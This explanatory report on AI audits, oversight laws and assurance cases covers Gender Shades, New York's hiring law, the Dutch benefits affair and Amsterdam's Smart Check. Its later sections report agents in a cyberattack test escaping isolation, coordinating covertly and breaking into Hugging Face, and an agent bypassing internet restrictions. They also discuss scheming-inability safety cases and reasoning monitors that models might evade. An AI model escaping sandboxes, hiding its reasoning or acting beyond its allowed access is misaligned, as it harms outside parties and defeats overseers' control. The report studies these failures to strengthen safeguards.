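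If everything were recorded, a reviewer might never find the relevant entry, and a leak could expose patients' private details. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant to the likely examiner, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They based this framework on legal reasoning and did not test it, so they did not measure how many more faults a reviewer would find with such records.

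### An internal audit in five stages

In an internal audit, an organisation's employees examine its system. They can see training data and early versions of the model, which outsiders usually can't, and they can stop a product before it harms anyone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for such audits, drawing on practice in aviation, medical devices and finance. The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy that has adopted five principles, including fairness and privacy. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and another wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

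Before any testing, the auditors do the **scoping**, asking what the system is for, which principles apply and who it could harm. An ethics review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The photo booth seems harmless at this point, but an error by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

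In the **mapping** stage, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and what they know about it. They interview engineers and managers, partly to find decisions that seemed sensible individually but cause trouble together. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways the system could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the list includes failures affecting autistic people and people from cultures where a straight face is expected in formal photographs.

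In the **artifact collection** stage, the auditors check whether the necessary documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and whom it covers, and a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that only 22% of the faces in its data belong to people over 46. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the team to write it, or they can work with the team to reconstruct it.

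Auditors focus their tests on the failures they consider most important. They try to make the system fail, for example with unusual expressions or with profiles of families that differ in race or income. They then give each risk a rating that combines the failure's likelihood and severity.

In the **reflection** stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead after its model is retrained on more varied faces, with the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The company might cancel the child abuse screening tool. All the documents go into a design history file so that someone could later reconstruct the main decisions.

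The procedure produces good records, but it is less clear about what standard a system must meet. An engineer can't tell from a principle such as "fairness" how close two groups' error rates must be, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable thresholds still have to be worked out. Management also might not act on the auditors' report, since the company may lose a client as a result. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and point out that internal audit is only one of several checks required in regulated industries. Both of their cases are hypothetical, so they show how an audit would proceed but not whether a company would cancel a profitable product.

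### Face analysis after Gender Shades

An external audit can put pressure on a company in ways its own employees can't. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that label faces in photographs as male or female. The faces were those of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, the programs mislabeled 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while the error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.0% for Microsoft's program and 0.3% for IBM's.

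Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 without telling any of them which other companies were tested, and published all the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

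| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap in points, 2017 | Gap in points, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not in first audit) | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not in first audit) | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two named companies did so after about 190 days. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, though they were still the group with the most errors. Overall accuracy also rose, so the companies didn't have to sacrifice it to narrow the gap.

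This is good evidence that the audit changed the products, especially since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. It falls short of an experiment, though. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also think that naming several competitors at once pressured each of them not to be the last to fix the problem. Kairos had responded publicly and sympathetically to the first audit, yet its program still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

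The companies may have fixed only what the audit measured. They didn't have the test photographs, but the paper contained enough information to recreate the set. A later US government study of 189 face recognition programs examined a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

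A company can also change how it measures errors. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found, but IBM counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident. Fixing one problem can also create another. IBM later built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

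### New York's hiring law

Gender Shades relied on publicity, whereas New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion unless it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year, published information about the audit and notified candidates.

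The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by race and sex. If a tool advances 25% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 18/25, or 0.72. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

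Few employers published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The data don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, or the most important one, or override the others. Two employers could use the same program to score applicants, and only the one that gives the score more weight than the interview would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and outsiders can't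 see how they decided.

If investigators find no published audit for an employer, the employer may therefore use no such tool, or use one that it considers outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report on an obscure page, or have decided to withhold a bad result. It can also send its notices by email or post instead of putting them on its website. *Null Compliance* uses its title for this situation, in which investigators can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 employers used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 18 that published audits did.

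Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that starts from a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may be because employers with worse ratios didn't publish theirs, though the tools may also be fair.

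The New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In a December 2025 report, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's own compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem where the comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

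Enforcement depends on complaints, and a job seeker who never learns that a program rejected her has no reason to complain. Legislators could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and to explain any exemption it claims. Failing to declare would then itself break the law, and an inspector with access to the employer's records could prove that a declaration was false. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and their value will also depend on who decides what the law covers, what the auditor can see, and what happens after a bad result.

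### The duty of human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or in deciding who receives public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

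The duty hasn't taken effect yet. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under European safety law. So there is no evidence yet on whether Article 14 improves decisions.

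Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Overseers will miss many of an algorithm's errors, but their presence reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the overseer.

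People do sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, staff were less likely to follow the child protection tool when its score was wrong, and in Dane County, the algorithm alone would have made less accurate bail decisions than the judge did. Removing the person could have made both services worse. This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't resolve Green's concern about legitimacy, because a law that requires oversight also applies to services where people catch no errors.

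In its defense, Article 14 demands more than a person's presence, since developers have to build systems that people can understand and stop. But parts of the standard are hard to test. The 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI presumably knew that it can be wrong, yet planted errors still misled them.

Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan before the agency adopts it. This would be slow, and it could leave in place a human process that is worse than the algorithm and that nobody ever had to justify. A regulator could apply the most useful part of his proposal under Article 14 by asking for a record of overrides and later outcomes, which would show whether the overseer raises or lowers the system's accuracy.

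### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, even though officials reviewed an algorithm's results and several bodies were entitled to ask questions. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), the tax administration began using a model in 2013 that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why they scored high, so she could not judge whether a score was a good reason to suspect a family.

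In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its risk indicators. The authority judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The model was only one cause. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency. Officials also applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its benefit for the whole year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some owing tens of thousands of euros. With a fairer model, the administration might have selected different families and treated them just as harshly.

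Warnings came years before anything changed. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who can investigate and advise but can't give orders, recommended compensation for 232 families from one investigation. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised in an internal memo that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 judges applied a strict reading of the law, accepted by the highest administrative court, that was part of the injustice.

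Journalists and two members of parliament kept attention on the matter. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. The committee established how the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts had each contributed to the injustice, which an audit of the model alone would not have shown. It could not determine how many of the families would have been spared if the administration had never used the model.

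### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

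The test should have kept the agents away from other companies' systems and from one another, but both barriers failed. Supervision failed too, because nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents during the three-day attack. For a week after it ended, OpenAI didn't know that it was the source, and the victim informed the public before OpenAI found out.

OpenAI's report linked the attack to the company's own test, which an outsider would have struggled to do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how the agents had behaved. Its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If a single agent had escaped, OpenAI could have looked for a fault in one place, but with hundreds cooperating, a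 safeguard that assumes each agent acts alone would not be enough.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is less certain than the counts of agents and messages, because investigators can't reliably infer a motive from agents' written reasoning. The experiments with planted hints showed that such reasoning can leave out what influenced the agents.

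OpenAI imposed the first consequences on itself. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, so someone the company had not chosen could examine its account. The changes had not yet solved the problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

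## Assurance cases and projects that combined the processes

Before a system is put into use, the people who run it can argue that it is good enough, using much of the same material that investigators use to find out why a system failed. This argument is called an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

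An assurance case starts with a claim about a stated use and divides it into sub-claims, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The case must also include an explanation of why the sub-claims together establish the main claim. A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the argument, and a good case lists the known defeaters with an answer to each.

### A case for the screening service

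Suppose the hospital claims that its screening service will find at least 75 of every 100 cancers over the next year with its current scanner. It could divide this claim into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in brightness don't remove a flag | Proof for changes of up to 1% on a set of test scans | The next patient's scan isn't in the set |
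| The model flags at least 80 of 100 cancers | External validation with two years of follow-up | The hospital's own patients may differ |
| The reader calls back at least 95% of the flagged people who have cancer | Review record matched with later diagnoses | She may do worse in a busy month |
| The hospital notices new failures and corrects them | Complaints route, with a named person who must trace each case | Some patients never complain |

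Together, the second and third sub-claims give the main figure, since 95% of 80 is 76. If the reader called back only 90% of the flagged people with cancer, the service would find 72, and the main claim would be false even though each figure looks acceptable on its own.

Without the external validation, the reader's 95% is a share of an unknown number, so the hospital can't estimate how many cancers the service finds. Without the review record, the hospital knows only that this number is between 0 and 80. Without the proof, the validation result still holds for scans like the ones tested, but a slight fault in the scanner might remove flags. Without the complaints route, the case is as strong when the service opens but gets weaker every month, because another clinic may diagnose the missed patients and nobody will trace the error back to the screening scan.

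The new scanner is a defeater, because its darker images fall outside the range of the proof and cast doubt on the validation. Staff can see from the written case which evidence they have to replace, which wouldn't be obvious from a folder of test reports.

The hospital also needs a claim that limits false alarms, because without one a reader could satisfy every sub-claim about finding cancers by calling back all 1,000 flagged people. Evidence can't settle what that limit should be, or whether finding 75 cancers in 100 is enough, so patients and readers should have a say in both.

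### Evidence from each stage of development

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) organises the evidence by the stage of development that produces it. In the first stage, data management, developers collect and label data and set some aside for testing. In the second, model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In the third, model verification, they test the model on the data set aside and may also prove properties of it. If it fails, they return to an earlier stage. In the last stage, deployment, they build the model into a larger system, monitor it and update it.

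For each stage, Ashmore and colleagues list the properties its product should have, review methods for achieving them and identify unsolved problems. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A set of scans from a single clinic might be accurate but incomplete, and more training on those scans wouldn't make it complete.

Their survey collects methods but doesn't cover how to assemble the results into an argument. A group at the University of York that included Calinescu and Paterson addressed this in 2021 with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS adds two stages at the beginning, in which developers describe the system and the model's role in it, then translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. The hospital would have to work out that finding 75 cancers in 100 requires a model that flags about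 80. Each of the six stages has a template argument that developers complete with their own evidence. AMLAS deals mainly with the model, so the hospital would still need a wider assurance case that covers the reader and the complaints route.

### Whether assurance cases prevent failures

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases reduce failures. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, treated it as an open question which research methods and settings could produce such evidence. The same year, Mallory Graydon of NASA gave a talk called *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*. The effect of safety cases is hard to study because serious accidents are rare. Industries that require safety cases also tend to have inspectors and strict engineering rules, which could explain any lower accident rate.

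Researchers have tried to measure how much confidence an assurance case deserves. According to Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods by altering the inventors' examples, and found that all 12 could give implausible results. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a case as a collection of evidence and ignoring its logic. Suppose a method averaged the scores of the hospital's four sub-claims. If three scored 0.95 and the missing external validation scored 0, the average would be a fairly high 0.71, even though nobody would know how many cancers the service finds.

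The best-known criticism of assurance cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The accident shows that an aircraft can have a completed safety case and still have a fatal defect that a careful analysis should have found, though one accident can't show how often this happens.

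One remedy is to make people argue against the case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend examining whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the case survives deliberate challenge, and what risks remain. Another remedy is to have outsiders challenge the case.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a trial of both remedies. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025. In the case, DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed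 it lacked sufficient ability in these respects.

DeepMind supported the first step partly with the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The second example is weaker because the reviewers had set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Both examples show that one change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, although they were accidents and so don't show that deliberate sabotage would go unnoticed. If a model could cause severe harm through such a change, tests of its stealth would not establish that it was safe.

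The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decision. They still considered the case unusually explicit compared with most public safety arguments for such models, which is partly why they could find so much to criticise. Their review is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in a case, but it doesn't show whether correcting those weaknesses would prevent an accident.

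### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to combine most of the processes in one project. The city wanted a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, without repeating the injustices of the childcare benefits affair. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center's version, the city gave them several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

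The model, called Smart Check, labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. According to the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the city trained it on historical data, and it used 15 items of information about each application. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post, identifies it as an explainable boosting machine. Caruana and colleagues noticed the fault about asthma patients in this kind of model, which is readable and has a curve for each item.

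The city had to compare the model's results across groups to find out whether it made more mistakes about one group than another, because the curves don't show this. In these tests, the first version was biased against migrants and men, so the city reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others.

A common version of reweighting gives each kind of case a weight equal to the number expected if group and result had no connection, divided by the actual number. Suppose the data contain 1,000 past investigations of migrants, 500 of which found a problem, and 1,000 of other people, 300 of which found one. Overall, 40% found a problem, so without a connection, 400 investigations in each group would have found one. The investigations that found a problem therefore get a weight of 400/500 for migrants and 400/300 for other people.

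| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Migrants, no problem | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| Others, problem found | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
| Others, no problem | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |

In the weighted data, 40% of the cases in each group have a problem, so inferring from other items who is a migrant doesn't help the model predict problems. But the weights come from old investigations, so they may correct too much or too little if new applicants differ from the people staff chose to investigate. Weights that balance migrants and others also may not balance men and women.

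The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. The council opposed the project, partly because it feared the model would discriminate. It couldn't stop the project, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications from April to July 2023.

In the pilot, the model was again biased, but against different people. The Digital Speaker reports that it unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's project summary confirms the bias against women and says the city scrapped the system as a result. The Pulitzer Center's version adds that the city found the system ineffective as well as unfair.

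The tests on past data detected the first bias, and reweighting appeared to remove it. The readable model showed how each item affected a score, which was useful for other purposes but didn't expose either bias. The council raised the right concern before the pilot, though it couldn't have predicted which groups the model would treat unfairly. Only the pilot revealed the new bias and the model's poor performance on current applications.

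During the pilot, a bad label could lead to an investigation of a real applicant. The city could have run the model without showing staff its labels, as the Mass General Brigham and Tufts hospitals did with the sepsis model. That would have protected applicants, but the city would not have learned whether the labels were right for applications that nobody investigated. As a test of the combined processes, the project was a partial success because the city found the fault within months and stopped the pilot, though it is often described as a failure of fair AI.

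### Levels of human oversight

The employee who checked Smart Check's labels could correct one application at a time, but she had no way to see that the model was unfair to women as a group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that separates these two tasks. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, that brought together researchers from fields including law and psychology.

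They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Somebody therefore has to be given the job, the training and the time to do it. They also distinguish the people who do a task with the machine from those who oversee how the task is going, and divide oversight into three levels.

| Level | What the overseer does | Example from the screening service |
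|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Corrects or stops single outputs | A senior radiologist corrects a decision before the patient hears of it |
| Systemic | Watches results over many cases and changes the system | An engineer finds that flags have become rarer since the new scanner arrived |
| Compliance | Enforces laws and contracts | An officer orders retraining after patients' complaints |

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to do this is a handover, in which a person takes over when the machine fails. Detecting the machine's errors is harder, and complementarity is the hardest to achieve. A hospital that says only that it has "a human in the loop" hasn't specified which of these it expects from that person.

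Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The hospital's reader would be in that position if her managers held her responsible for the 20 cancers in scans she never sees. The framework helps to identify such mismatches. Gaube and colleagues developed it by reasoning from existing research in several fields, and trials are needed to show whether services that adopt it have fewer failures.

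### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A model can cause harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most capable models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for its results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that comes with new abilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

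*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that safety cases for current systems could argue that the systems lack dangerous abilities. Cases for more dangerous systems would have to argue that safeguards work, or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's guidelines are of the second kind. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks. They should train it inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and have models attack the sandboxes to find gaps. A live monitoring system should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. The program that grades a model's work should not see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. The guidelines cover training by reinforcement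 learning but not deployment.

They also cover the organisation. Staff should write down their dissent before a run, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary published days later, considered the full list far better than current practice, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted more people to have a veto, and he wanted developers to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Recording attempts matters for a safety case because, if a sandbox stopped 99 attempts to escape and one succeeded, a log of successful escapes would contain a single entry and would not show how much the case depends on the sandbox.

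OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. The company had also disconnected its frontier training computers from the internet. Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the company's account.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Transluce, will see safety case documentation during a six-week engagement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the assessments but pointed out that they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother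 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which staff some of the assessors speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism.

Written dissent works only if employees dare to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. They deny sharing information improperly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but a company that relies on its staff to find defeaters should want to know whether they are afraid to speak.

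OpenAI has since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. They left open who would enforce this. One proposed measure of ability is how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

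### Why another check may add little

After the incidents of 2026, many people called for more safeguards. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities, wants AI companies to have "layers of redundancy" like those of a nuclear power plant, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, because a fault that one layer misses will probably get past any others with the same weakness.

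The hospital's safeguards could easily share a flaw if its records list the 20 missed patients as healthy and engineers use those records for every check. Favourable reports on the model, a second model and the reader would then look like three separate pieces of evidence, although all of them would depend on the same wrong labels.

The assessment of OpenAI by Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will examine: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, demanding tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The evidence for the second and third claims depends partly on the fourth, because a monitor that reads models' reasoning may overlook an attempt that the reasoning doesn't mention. Korbak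 and colleagues warn that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor, which would weaken several parts of the case.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the systems they review. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones, such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If these agents tend to misread the same passages as the company's automated monitors, the outside review will miss what the monitors missed.

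Checks can also weaken one another when each party counts on the other. Suppose one careful person misses 10% of faults. Two careful people working independently would miss 1%. If both relax and each misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is hardly better than one careful person. If each misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, and adding the second check has made the service worse.

This happened with the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ was supposed to check it as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading the reports, and that everyone else was reassured because they thought it had been checked.

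An organisation can test for both problems by planting faults and running each check alone to see which ones it catches. It can also add a check that uses different evidence. A cancer registry, for example, would eventually reveal nearly all of the 20 missed cancers. Having readers check a random sample of 1,000 unflagged scans would double the number of scans they have to read and find about one of the 20.
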